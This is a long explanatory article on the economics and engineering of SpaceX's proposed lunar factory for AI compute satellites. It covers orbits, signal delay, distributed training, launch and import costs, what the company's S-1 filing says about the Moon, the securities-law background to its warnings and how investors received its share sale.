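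An orbit around the Sun has the most room, and its sunlight is uninterrupted, so the satellites would need no batteries for eclipses. Their radiators could be around 10 percent smaller than AI1's, because they would no longer absorb heat from Earth. However, the satellites would drift away from Earth. Each year, one that escapes Earth's gravity with 0.1 km/s of speed left would move about 9.5 million kilometers farther ahead of the planet or behind it, adding about a minute to the round-trip signal delay. After some 50 years it would be on the far side of the Sun.

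A small burn could stop the drift. SpaceX could also park satellites around one of the two balance points 1.5 million kilometers from Earth. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits one of them using very little fuel. A message takes 10 seconds to get there and back. For the lunar output Musk describes, the balance points and wider solar orbits make the most sense, which matches his wording.

### What kinds of work can wait

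SpaceX is selling the Earth-orbit satellites partly on low latency. In the June video that The Singju Post transcribed, Musk said AI1 would fly at 600 to 800 kilometers, about 3 milliseconds away. SpaceX's Starmind page advertises results from "low-latency, sun-synchronous orbit." In the S-1, SpaceX lists low latency among the structural advantages of orbital computing and defines a low-latency network as one with a delay under 70 milliseconds. Light travels 21,000 kilometers in that time, so even a one-way message from geostationary orbit would take too long. SpaceX would therefore have to sell the lunar satellites' computing on something other than low latency.

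Distance is less of a problem for services that run on the satellite itself. The S-1 says that internet service through geostationary satellites often has delays above 500 milliseconds. In those systems, a request travels up to the satellite and down to a computer on the ground, and the answer returns the same way. If the computer is on the satellite, the signal travels between the ground and the satellite twice instead of four times, which cuts the minimum delay to 240 milliseconds.

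A delay of 2.6 seconds would ruin a spoken conversation, where people usually reply within a few tenths of a second. It would be a nuisance in a typed chat, but many AI models already take longer than that to start answering. Ten seconds would probably drive away most chat users who had a choice, and a delay of minutes would drive away the rest.

For longer jobs, the number of exchanges with Earth matters more than the length of the job. Suppose an AI agent has to consult websites or databases on Earth 1,000 times, one after another. This adds four minutes of waiting from geostationary orbit, 43 minutes from the Moon's distance and nearly three hours from the balance points. From the far side of the Sun it adds 23 days, and the signals would need a relay to get around it. But if the agent has all its files and tools on board and reports once at the end, the delay is only one round trip.

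Mathematical searches, simulations, drug screening and large software projects could often tolerate slow answers, as could batch processing, such as summarizing a million documents overnight. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have sold batch processing at half the normal price to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. The discount suggests that a chip far from Earth would earn less than one nearby.

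### Training across separate satellites

Training an AI model is harder to spread across satellites than running one. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some of the data, then combine their corrections to the model before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers being corrected), each set of corrections is about 16 trillion bits. AI1's laser links should carry about a trillion bits a second, so sending one set would take about 16 seconds. If the calculation took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle most of the time.

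Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the trillion-parameter example, the groups would spend 16 seconds exchanging data after about 83 minutes of work, so a few seconds of signal delay would hardly matter. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents.

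That model was about a hundredth the size of the example. A frontier model would also need thousands of satellites, and thousands of separate copies are unlikely to learn as efficiently as eight. SpaceX would probably have to fly satellites in tight groups that act as one machine, then use something like DiLoCo between the groups.

Google has studied such groups for Project Suncatcher, its proposal for data centers in orbit. Its 2025 design has 81 satellites in a formation about two kilometers across. In a laboratory test, one pair of optical transceivers carried 800 billion bits a second in each direction. Formations should be easier to hold around the Sun than around Earth, because there is no air drag and the differences in gravity that pull neighboring satellites apart are about 30 million times weaker.

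Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the scores its answers receive, may suit distant satellites better. Each satellite could make attempts independently, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only the useful ones.

### Lasers over long distances

A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the received signal weakens with the square of the distance. If AI1's links carry a trillion bits a second over 1,000 kilometers, the same equipment would carry about 7 million bits a second at the Moon's distance. Restoring the full rate would take telescopes about 20 times as wide at both ends, or much stronger lasers.

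NASA has tested slower links over these distances. In 2013 it sent 622 million bits a second from lunar orbit to the ground. In December 2023 its Psyche spacecraft sent 267 million bits a second from 31 million kilometers away, and four months later it sent 25 million bits a second from 226 million kilometers.

Even the slowest of these rates could carry a lot of text. A satellite that generated 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, would send 16 million bits a second, which would fit within Psyche's slower link. But NASA used a telescope five meters wide to receive that signal, and SpaceX could not build one for every satellite, so it would need relay stations to gather results from many satellites and pass them to Starlink.

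A terawatt of satellites would produce about 133 trillion bits a second, well within the more than 700 trillion that SpaceX says in its S-1 Starlink can already deliver. A thousand terawatts would produce about 190 times Starlink's present capacity. Most of that output would have to stay in space, where other AI systems would read it and send their conclusions to Earth.

### How much of the Sun this would use

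In the S-1, SpaceX names "Kardashev Type II status," the use of a star's whole output, as an eventual goal. Dividing the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts by the largest yearly output Musk has stated in watts, 1,000 terawatts or 10¹⁵ watts, gives:

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 3.8 × 10¹¹

Each year's 1,000 terawatts of satellites would therefore use one part in 380 billion of the Sun's output. At that rate, it would take about 27 times the age of the universe to use all of it. Still, 1,000 terawatts is around 50 times the power that civilization now uses for everything.

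Growth would shorten the wait. If the factory began at 1,000 terawatts a year and doubled its output every year, its satellites would together reach Musk's target of a millionth of the Sun's output, which he calls a "microsol," in the nineteenth year. Material would then become the limit. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a microsol of satellites would weigh 3,800 trillion tons. Even if every ton of rock became a ton of satellite, supplying that from the Moon would require digging up its entire surface to a depth of about 33 meters. In the June video, Musk said that a civilization using 1 percent of the Sun's output would be "extremely kick-ass." At that ratio of power to weight, the satellites needed would weigh about half as much as the Moon.

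## What it would cost and when the Moon would beat Earth

SpaceX's economic argument for the lunar factory is that most of a satellite's mass would no longer have to be launched from Earth. In its S-1, SpaceX wrote that it aims to "significantly reduce costs and terrestrial resource constraints" by moving heavy, energy-hungry manufacturing to the Moon. The filing's description of the plan gives no price for the factory, a lunar satellite or freight to the lunar surface, but the filing does include figures for reaching low Earth orbit, which allow a rough comparison. The last row of the table is an estimate based on current fuel prices.

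| Way to reach low Earth orbit | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Historical average | $18,500 |
| Falcon 9, 2010 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy, 2018 | $1,400 |
| Starship, SpaceX's goal | $185 or less |
| Starship, propellant alone | About $10 |

Because SpaceX has to launch about ten tons for every ton it lands on the Moon, landing a kilogram would cost at least $1,850 even if Starship met its goal. The lander also stays on the Moon, and if each one cost $50 million to build, which is only a guess, that would add $500 per kilogram for a 100-ton load. The total would still be far below current prices. Astrobotic, an American company that builds small lunar landers, has advertised a price of $1.2 million per kilogram.

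### The break-even mass

The simplest model ignores imports. SpaceX pays once for the base, factory and launcher, then saves some money on every kilogram of satellite it would otherwise have launched from Earth:

Break-even mass = fixed cost / saving per kilogram

If the fixed cost is $1 trillion and the saving is $100 per kilogram, SpaceX has to build ten billion kilograms (ten million tons) of satellites to break even. At 100 kilowatts per ton, that is one terawatt of compute. A factory that made a terawatt a year would break even after one year of full production, and one that made a gigawatt a year would take a thousand years.

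The trillion dollars is only an illustration, but it seems reasonable given NASA's budget for its proposed Moon base. That base would cost $30 billion and land about 214 tons, or $140 million per ton. At that rate, a 10,000-ton factory would cost $1.4 trillion. SpaceX should be able to spend much less per ton, since NASA's figure covers a good deal besides hardware and SpaceX could build many copies of the same machine. But 10,000 tons is small for a factory that has to produce on this scale, even if it makes most of what it needs to expand.

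Freight would be a small part of the cost. Landing 10,000 tons at $1,850 per kilogram would cost $18.5 billion, and the 100 abandoned ships would add about $5 billion at the guessed price. Nearly all the rest of the trillion would go into designing, building and operating machines that nobody has made before, so cheaper rockets would do little to reduce the total.

Interest makes small factories look even worse. SpaceX was paying 4.58 percent on a bridge loan in March 2026. At that rate, a trillion dollars of debt would cost about $46 billion a year. If the factory saved $100 per kilogram, it would have to make 46 gigawatts of satellites a year just to cover the interest.

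### What imports do to the saving

A lunar satellite also needs parts from Earth, and those parts take the expensive route. Adding them changes the saving:

Saving per kilogram = L(1 − rf) − m

Here L is the cost of launching a kilogram from Earth to low orbit, r is the cost of landing a kilogram on the Moon divided by L, and f is the imported fraction. The last term, m, is how much more it costs to make a kilogram of satellite on the Moon and launch it with the mass driver than to make it on Earth.

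If r is 10 and f is a tenth, the first term is zero, because importing a tenth of the satellite to the Moon costs as much as launching all of it from Earth. Building satellites on the Moon would then be cheaper only if parts cost less to make there than on Earth, which seems unlikely while every repair may need a spare part from Earth.

Based on the rough parts list for AI1, 29 to 50 percent of the satellite's mass would have to come from Earth. At 29 percent, delivering those parts to the Moon would cost 2.9 times as much as launching the finished satellite from Earth. To break even on freight alone, SpaceX would have to cut the imports for a 2.1-ton satellite from 600 kilograms to 210, but the processors, memory and circuit boards on the list already weigh 250 kilograms.

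The Moon compares better if the satellites have to be far from Earth. A ship carrying 100 tons of Earth-built satellites from low orbit toward the Moon's distance needs about 300 tons of propellant, so the delivery takes about four launches, three of them by tankers. Importing parts to the Moon then costs less than sending whole satellites from Earth if the imported fraction is below about 40 percent, which SpaceX might manage. But customers have little reason to prefer a distant satellite, so this comparison matters only once low Earth orbit is full or regulators refuse to allow more satellites there.

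The thresholds are the same if launches are scarce rather than expensive. Suppose SpaceX can launch at most ten million tons a year. It can either put a terawatt of Earth-built satellites into low orbit or land about a million tons of parts on the Moon. Those parts are enough for one terawatt of lunar satellites at 10 percent imports, or ten terawatts at 1 percent.

Even if Earth sent only bare chips, which weigh about 8,000 tons per terawatt, a million tons would be enough for 125 terawatts, an eighth of Musk's largest figure.

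All of this suggests a slow start, though it gives no firm date. In the scheme by Metzger and colleagues, electronics imports fall to 1 percent only with the fifth generation of machines, roughly 10 to 50 years after the first landing. SpaceX has not yet landed anything on the Moon, so lunar satellites look unlikely to be cheaper than Earth-built ones before the 2040s, and it could easily take much longer.

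### Cheaper Starships help both sides

SpaceX needs cheap Starship flights to build the factory, but cheap flights also reduce how much the factory saves. The table assumes a fixed cost of $1 trillion, a landing cost ten times the launch cost, and equal manufacturing costs on the Moon and Earth.

| Launch cost per kilogram | Saving per kilogram, 1% imported | Break-even output | Saving per kilogram, 5% imported | Break-even output |
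|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | $1,260 | 0.08 TW | $700 | 0.14 TW |
| $185 | $167 | 0.6 TW | $93 | 1.1 TW |
| $50 | $45 | 2.2 TW | $25 | 4 TW |
| $10 | $9 | 11 TW | $5 | 20 TW |

The financial case for the factory is strongest when launches are expensive, but that is also when SpaceX is least able to build it. At Starship's launch cost goal of $185, the factory would have to make around a terawatt of satellites to pay for itself. At $10, it would have to make 11 to 20 terawatts.

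Abandoning the landers makes this worse. If launches cost $185 per kilogram, losing a $50 million ship on each delivery raises the landing cost from 10 times the launch cost to about 13 times. If launches cost $10 per kilogram, it raises the landing cost to 60 times the launch cost, and imports would have to stay below 2 percent. At that launch price, SpaceX would probably bring the ships back to Earth, even though each delivery would then need 16 tankers instead of nine. With returning ships, the landing cost would be about 17 times the launch cost, or 12 times if the base supplied oxygen for the return trip.

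Philip Metzger, lead author of the scheme for growing lunar industry, made a good counterargument in 2023. He argued that propellant made from lunar ice could undercut propellant from Earth no matter how cheap launches became, because cheaper launches also make it cheaper to deliver the mining equipment. That can hold for propellant, which contains no imported parts and sells to customers already in space. It applies less well to AI satellites, because each one needs imported parts and the fixed cost is mostly engineering.

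### Is fuel the expensive part?

Patrick Suermann, the construction professor, told Kovac in August that a lunar factory would be wise because "the most expensive part of a launch is the fuel." The Moon's lower gravity would save most of that fuel, so he expects satellites launched from there to be cheaper.

Published figures suggest that propellant is a small part of the price of launching today's rockets. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analyzed the S-1 on his blog, puts a Falcon 9 launch at $67 million. Musk said in 2011 that the rocket's propellant cost about $200,000, which is 0.3 percent of that price. Most of the money pays for hardware, staff and the upper stage, which SpaceX discards on each flight.

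Starship burns far more, roughly 1,100 tons of methane and 4,000 tons of oxygen per flight. If purified liquid methane costs $500 a ton and liquid oxygen $120, the propellant costs about $1 million, close to the $900,000 Musk gave in 2019. For 100 tons of cargo, that is $10 per kilogram, or about 5 percent of SpaceX's goal of $185.

Suermann could be right later. SpaceX expects the cost of reaching orbit to eventually "approach the cost of fuel," and if it succeeds, fuel will be the largest part of that cost. But the Moon would then save only $10 per kilogram, even if a lunar launch cost nothing and the satellite needed no imports, so a trillion-dollar factory would have to make ten terawatts of satellites to recover its cost.

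His argument is stronger when applied to machinery than to fuel. SpaceX needs an enormous rocket to overcome Earth's gravity, and a mass driver would remove the need for most of that hardware. Whether this saves money depends on how cheaply SpaceX can reuse the rocket and how much the mass driver costs to build.

### The Moon does not make chips cheaper

The processors probably cost more than the rest of the satellite. One of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks sells for $3 million to $4 million. SpaceX acknowledged in the S-1 that moving computers to space would not by itself meaningfully change what it pays for processors. It hopes to get cheaper chips from Terafab, which will be on Earth and would help data centers on the ground just as much.

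The next table compares an AI1 built on Earth with a lunar version that needs 600 kilograms of imports, the parts list's lower estimate. It assumes that the processors cost $3.5 million, that the other parts cost $500 per kilogram, and that Starship reaches its goal of $185 per kilogram. It also assumes, very generously, that every part made on the Moon is free and that the mass driver costs nothing to use.

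| Cost per satellite | Built on Earth, sent to low orbit | Built on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and boards | $3.50 million | $3.50 million |
| Other parts that must come from Earth | $0.18 million | $0.18 million |
| Parts the Moon might supply | $0.75 million | Free |
| Freight from Earth | $0.39 million | $1.11 million |
| **Total** | **$4.81 million** | **$4.79 million** |

The two satellites cost practically the same, before counting any of the trillion dollars SpaceX would have to recover. The extra freight for the lunar version costs almost as much as SpaceX saves on parts. If SpaceX later cut the imports to 100 kilograms without raising the price of the chips, the lunar version would cost about $1.1 million less, a worthwhile saving but at best nearly a quarter of the satellite's price.

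Delays matter as much as freight costs. Musk told employees in August that each watt of AI compute is worth $30 to $50 a year in revenue (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*). At that rate, an AI1 would earn $3.6 million to $6 million a year, and launching it from Earth would cost as much as it earns in three to six weeks. Chips sent to a lunar factory would have to wait for a landing and then for assembly. A delay of about a month could cancel the entire saving on launch, and the chips would lose value as newer models came out.

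High revenue could also make lunar production worthwhile. If launches from Earth reached a ceiling while customers were still paying $30 a year for each watt, SpaceX could make money on lunar satellites that cost several times as much as Earth-built ones, because they would add capacity that couldn't be launched from Earth. But that price is unlikely to hold at the scale planned for the Moon. A terawatt at $30 per watt would bring in $30 trillion a year, about the size of the US economy. The price of compute would have to fall a long way before customers could buy the first terawatt, let alone a thousand.

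### What independent studies find

Recent cost studies deal mainly with data centers in Earth orbit, but they help show what the lunar factory would be competing against.

The most detailed comparison comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research center in California. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) compares satellites with the buildings, power and cooling that a ground data center needs, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, which the study treats as typical, SpaceX could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching a satellite to match the ground cost. Falcon 9's public launch price alone is about $3,400 per kilogram. The $250 to $1,000 also has to cover links to the ground, operations, idle time and early failures.

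Turyshev and SpaceX disagree mainly about mass. AI1 is supposed to weigh about 17.5 kilograms per kilowatt of average power, and SpaceX assumes 10 or less in its S-1. In Turyshev's design, the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt. Its solar panels are only slightly larger for their power than AI1's, so SpaceX is counting on much lighter hardware. If AI1 weighs what the company implies, the allowance rises to between $570 and $2,300 per kilogram.

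*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Musk's figure of 10,000 tons per gigawatt and assumes a launch cost of $200 per kilogram. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $2 billion, which the study describes as modest compared with the capital cost of a ground data center. At the rack price used above, the chips would cost about $29 billion. According to Google's 2025 study for Project Suncatcher, launch at about $200 per kilogram might cost roughly as much per kilowatt each year as electricity for a ground data center, and SpaceX and others could reach that price by the mid-2030s.

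*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a more cautious assessment that drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, concludes that data centers in space are technically feasible now but cannot yet compete on cost with those on the ground. It identifies a better market in processing data that satellites collect, such as images of Earth. Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion about the first uses of such data centers.

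SpaceX told investors that, once Starship and the satellites are operating at scale, putting compute in orbit will initially cost less than building other companies' data centers on the ground. Under the assumptions in the satellite table, AI1's body and launch would cost about $11,000 per kilowatt, near the bottom of Turyshev's range for ground infrastructure, so the claim is plausible if Starship meets its goal. At Falcon 9's price, they would cost about $67,000 per kilowatt, far above the range.

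Comparing initial costs favors satellites, though, because a ground building can last 20 years and house several generations of chips, while a satellite might last five. Over those lifetimes, the satellite would cost about $2,200 per kilowatt each year. The ground infrastructure would cost $500 to $2,000, plus around $600 for electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these numbers, orbit and ground cost about the same, and both are much easier to build than the lunar alternative.

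Lunar satellite factories have received far less economic study. Studies of lunar industry have mostly estimated the cost of propellant, oxygen or the growth of the machines themselves, so the fixed cost, the largest number in the calculation, is also the least certain. If SpaceX could build everything for $100 billion, it would break even at a tenth of the output in the tables. But if the satellites were 29 percent imported, the factory would still never break even, because it would lose money on each one.

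### What SpaceX can afford

SpaceX raised a net $85.7 billion from its share sale in June and another $25 billion from bonds, according to StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It ended that month with $100 billion in cash and securities, a tenth of the illustrative $1 trillion.

The company lost $2.6 billion from operations in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But in the third quarter it made an operating profit of $2.79 billion and a net profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). AI brought in $7.56 billion of that revenue, including payments from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity on the ground.

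SpaceX is spending far more than it earns. Its capital spending was about $10 billion in the first quarter, $18.4 billion in the second and $19.6 billion in the third. Most of this goes to AI, which accounted for $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That left about $3.2 billion for rockets and Starlink together. ICTbusiness reported that the whole space business accounted for $1.2 billion of capital spending in the second quarter.

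Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that capital spending will rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and that debt will rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. A trillion dollars would cover about five years of capital spending at the 2028 rate. In *SpaceX + xAI Merger, IPO, Data Centers and Moon Base*, Pueyo prices Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data center, at $44 billion. A trillion dollars would buy about 23 data centers like it, which could start earning money within months.

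SpaceX does not appear to have disclosed a lunar budget. In December 2025, its finance chief listed Moonbase Alpha among the uses for new money, but when SpaceX described in its second-quarter results how it could invest its cash, it named only Starship, Starlink satellites and AI. The list of plans at the front of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter includes Starship and Terafab but not the Moon. The company reports its results in three segments, for space, connectivity and AI, so early lunar spending might not appear as a separate item.

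SpaceX could pay for a lunar factory over a decade or so if it meets Musk's revenue targets. He now expects the company to take in $1 trillion a year by 2030, according to StatementDog's summary. A first experiment would cost much less. At NASA's $140 million per ton, a 100-ton seed factory would cost about $14 billion, slightly less than the $15 billion or more that SpaceX has already spent developing Starship.

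## What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's S-1 is a useful check on what Musk says about the lunar factory in talks, because investors can sue a company over what it writes when it sells them shares. SpaceX produced at least four versions before its shares began trading on June 12, 2026. It submitted *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on March 30 and *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 7. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts early drafts in confidence so that its staff can ask for changes before investors read them. SpaceX published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20 and revised it on June 1 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

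### How the lunar plan changed

SpaceX's stated ambition hardly changed between March and June. Both times, it ended its mission statement with "a base on the Moon and cities on other planets." The only two growth strategies it listed for its space business were lifting more payload per launch and establishing "the lunar economy," by which it means cargo transport, manufacturing and energy production on the Moon. In both versions, SpaceX also predicted "trillion-dollar markets on the Moon, Mars, and beyond," a phrase that City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes from the public filing.

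Part of the lunar text comes almost word for word from Musk's February memo, with small changes that matter legally. Musk wrote that once Starship had landed cargo on the Moon, "it will be possible" to establish a permanent presence, and that factories there "can" use lunar resources to make satellites. In the June text, SpaceX says only that it believes a permanent presence will be possible and that the factories "could" use those resources. The company added that the factories could make "millions" of satellites, and left out the memo's next claim, that the Moon could supply 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year.

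"Millions" of satellites is hard to reconcile with the "petawatt-scale" constellation that SpaceX describes elsewhere in the filing. A petawatt would take about 8.3 billion satellites the size of AI1. With only a few million, each would have to supply hundreds of megawatts, as much as a large data center on the ground uses. SpaceX may have much bigger satellites in mind, or it may not have worked out the numbers.

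Between March and June, SpaceX also added the lunar mass driver to its glossary, defining it as "a launch system that we intend to build on the Moon's surface." This statement of intent is firmer than the company's language about factories, which expresses only a belief about what is possible. The definition gives no size, cost or date.

The warnings changed more than the plan did:

| Subject | March 30 draft | June 1 amendment |
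|---|---|---|
| Technology for a lunar economy | In early stages and unproven | Unproven, or "technologies that do not exist" |
| Future markets that are emerging or do not exist | In-orbit manufacturing, asteroid mining and human augmentation, as examples | A longer list that includes lunar transport, energy and manufacturing |
| Timing | Growth may take longer than expected | The timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine" |
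| Commercial success | May never come | May never come |

In its June list of markets, SpaceX described the market for cargo transport to the Moon as "still emerging" and said the markets for energy production and manufacturing there "do not exist today." These three activities make up its lunar growth strategy.

SpaceX toned down some of its claims about Earth orbit too. In March it said it had accomplished "all the key technical challenges" of turning internet satellites into AI satellites, but by June it had dropped the word "all."

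SEC staff may have asked for some of the blunter language. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) compares SpaceX's revisions with the SEC's letters, which became public in July, and finds that changes to the risk factors were among those that matched the SEC's comments. The review took four rounds, and the first letter, dated April 24, contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 share offerings. SpaceX may still have strengthened the lunar warnings on its own.

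SpaceX wrote the milder warnings without prompting from the SEC's letter. They were already in the March draft, and Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported them on April 21, three days before the SEC sent its comments.

The SEC's staff review a filing to check whether the company has told investors what they need to know, not whether its plans will work. According to the filing's cover, the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate.

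### A $28.5 trillion market without the Moon

SpaceX told investors that it had identified the largest "actionable total addressable market" in human history. A total addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer. SpaceX estimated its own at $28.5 trillion in both March and June, excluding China and Russia.

| Market | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
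| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Starlink broadband and mobile | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Space-enabled solutions | $370 billion | 1% |

None of these categories is for lunar industry. SpaceX calls the total its "quantifiable" market and lists lunar energy and manufacturing separately, under "Future Markets." SpaceX named 41 reports and other sources for its market and industry data in the May and June versions, and none of their titles mentions the Moon. The $370 billion might include a little lunar cargo work for NASA, but the estimate almost certainly includes no revenue from lunar factories.

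Satellites built on the Moon would sell computing, though, so they could earn money in the AI markets, and the estimate can be used to work out how much lunar output customers could pay for. If the $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure is a yearly figure, as such estimates usually are, customers could buy 80 gigawatts of compute at $30 per watt per year, the low end of the revenue Musk claims. SpaceX hopes to launch more than that from Earth every year.

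Some of what businesses spend on AI applications would also pay for compute, which would support a larger fleet. But even if customers spent all $28.5 trillion on compute, a fleet of 1,000 terawatts would earn less than 3 cents per watt a year, about a thousandth of Musk's figure.

### The money raised and Musk's shares

In the March draft, SpaceX said it would use the proceeds to expand its AI computing infrastructure, improve its rockets and launch sites, enlarge its satellite constellations and cover general corporate purposes. It did not mention the Moon there, although its finance chief had listed Moonbase Alpha among the uses in December. On June 3, according to Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO*, the company told regulators it expected to raise $75 billion, though it eventually raised more.

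Despite the omission, some of the money could still go toward the Moon. Every stage of the plan needs Starship, which counts as a rocket improvement, and "general corporate purposes" could cover almost anything. Musk also controls enough votes to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, including who sits on the board, so other shareholders could not outvote him if he later wanted to spend heavily on a lunar factory.

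Musk has a personal financial reason to pursue the plan. SpaceX has issued him about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but will keep only if the company meets certain targets. About 302 million of them depend on data centers in space reaching 100 terawatts. The other billion require a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Both awards also require SpaceX's market value to reach set levels.

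The Moon is not named in either target, but the one for data centers would be very hard to reach without it. If each satellite lasted five years, launching a terawatt of satellites a year from Earth would never keep more than five terawatts running. A fleet of 100 terawatts would need 20 terawatts of new satellites every year to replace the ones that wore out. SpaceX would need a lunar factory or some other way to far exceed the limit Musk expects for Earth.

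### What the warnings mean in law

SEC rules require companies to describe the main risks of buying their shares. The risk factors take up 38 pages in the May 20 version. Reuters notes that they are meant to tell investors what could go wrong and to protect the company from later lawsuits.

SpaceX needs that protection because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue for their losses if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. They usually don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts carefully, but the company cannot.

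Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings. However, Congress excluded statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering, so the law does not protect the predictions in SpaceX's S-1, even though the filing includes a section on forward-looking statements.

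SpaceX can still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older rule made by judges. Under this doctrine, a court may find that a forecast was not misleading if specific warnings accompanied it. In 1993 a federal appeals court used it to reject a suit over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus predicted that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also explained in detail why it might not. SpaceX therefore has a good reason to say outright that lunar manufacturing does not exist, since a vague warning would protect it less.

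SpaceX added the phrase "we believe" when it adapted Musk's memo, and the phrase has a legal use. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a company is not liable for a sincere opinion just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it left out facts, such as an internal study that contradicted the opinion, and the omission made the opinion misleading.

Under these rules, shareholders would probably have no case if SpaceX simply failed to build the factory. They might have one if they could prove that the company never intended to build the mass driver, or that it hid evidence that the plan could not work. SpaceX also warned investors that its bylaws require arbitration in some disputes, which could limit their ability to pursue certain claims.

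SpaceX has filed regular public reports since its shares began trading, so the predictions on its August earnings call could now qualify for protection under the 1995 law. Musk probably took less legal risk by making his lunar predictions on that call than he would have in the S-1.

### Legal caution or a real gap

The warnings are weak evidence of what SpaceX believes, because the law gives every company a strong reason to include them. The same June warning covers AI satellites and chip manufacturing, and SpaceX is clearly serious about the satellites, since it has a license and a factory plan for them. It is also true that much of the technology for a lunar economy does not exist yet. Some readers still took the warnings as an admission that SpaceX doubts its own plans. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts them with Musk's promises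 from earlier in the year.

The statements about timing are harder to explain as routine caution. On June 1, SpaceX told investors that it might be impossible to determine when it would deploy 100 gigawatts a year in Earth orbit or establish a lunar economy. About a week later, Musk said in his video that his best guess was that SpaceX might reach the 100-gigawatt rate by the end of 2029. The two statements conflict less because he presented the date as a guess, but they still conflict. In February, he had also said that a lunar city was possible in less than ten years.

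SpaceX's sales pitch was also more confident than its filing. Before a share sale, a company presents itself to investors in a series of meetings called a roadshow. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Forces Investors to Bet on Musk's Entangled AI Empire* (2026) reports that SpaceX made a nearly 18-minute roadshow video promoting a thriving lunar economy and asteroid mining. In its filing, SpaceX warned that lunar manufacturing and asteroid mining do not exist today and might never make money.

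The speech and the filing do seem to differ on timing and scale, though there is little sign that SpaceX was hiding doubts about whether it wants a lunar factory. It kept the Moon in its mission and added the mass driver. But it has not given investors, or published elsewhere, an engineering case for the Moon like the one it made for its orbital plans. For its 100-gigawatt goal in Earth orbit, SpaceX stated the compute per ton, the tonnage and the Starship payload it assumed. It said the satellites would at first need about five times the solar output of its next Starlink design, and that the goal required no fundamental technological advances.

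SpaceX also described a smaller business that would not need the Moon. It told investors that deploying about 10 gigawatts a year in Earth orbit, a tenth of its long-term goal, could still bring "strong economic returns."

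## How the plan was received

Investors were eager to buy SpaceX shares in June 2026, but three detailed valuations published that month did not value the lunar factory separately. Most debate about the company has been about AI, debt, Mars and Musk's habit of missing his target dates.

### What investors paid for

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, and gave its banks an option to buy 83.3 million more (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time*, 2026). On June 12, the first day of trading, the shares rose 19 percent to $160.95, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Michigan Public, 2026). They ended their first week 37 percent above the offer price (Bloomberg Tax, *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price*, 2026). But the company lost more than $600 billion of market value over three trading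 sessions in June (Global News, *SpaceX stock value drops $600B in 3 days after initial launch*, 2026).

The shares later lost these gains and ended October at $134.72, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). On November 20 they closed at $127.79, 43 percent below their high of $225.64, according to International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy SpaceX Stock?* (2026). Figures in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a close of about $132 on December 4, about 2 percent below the offer price.

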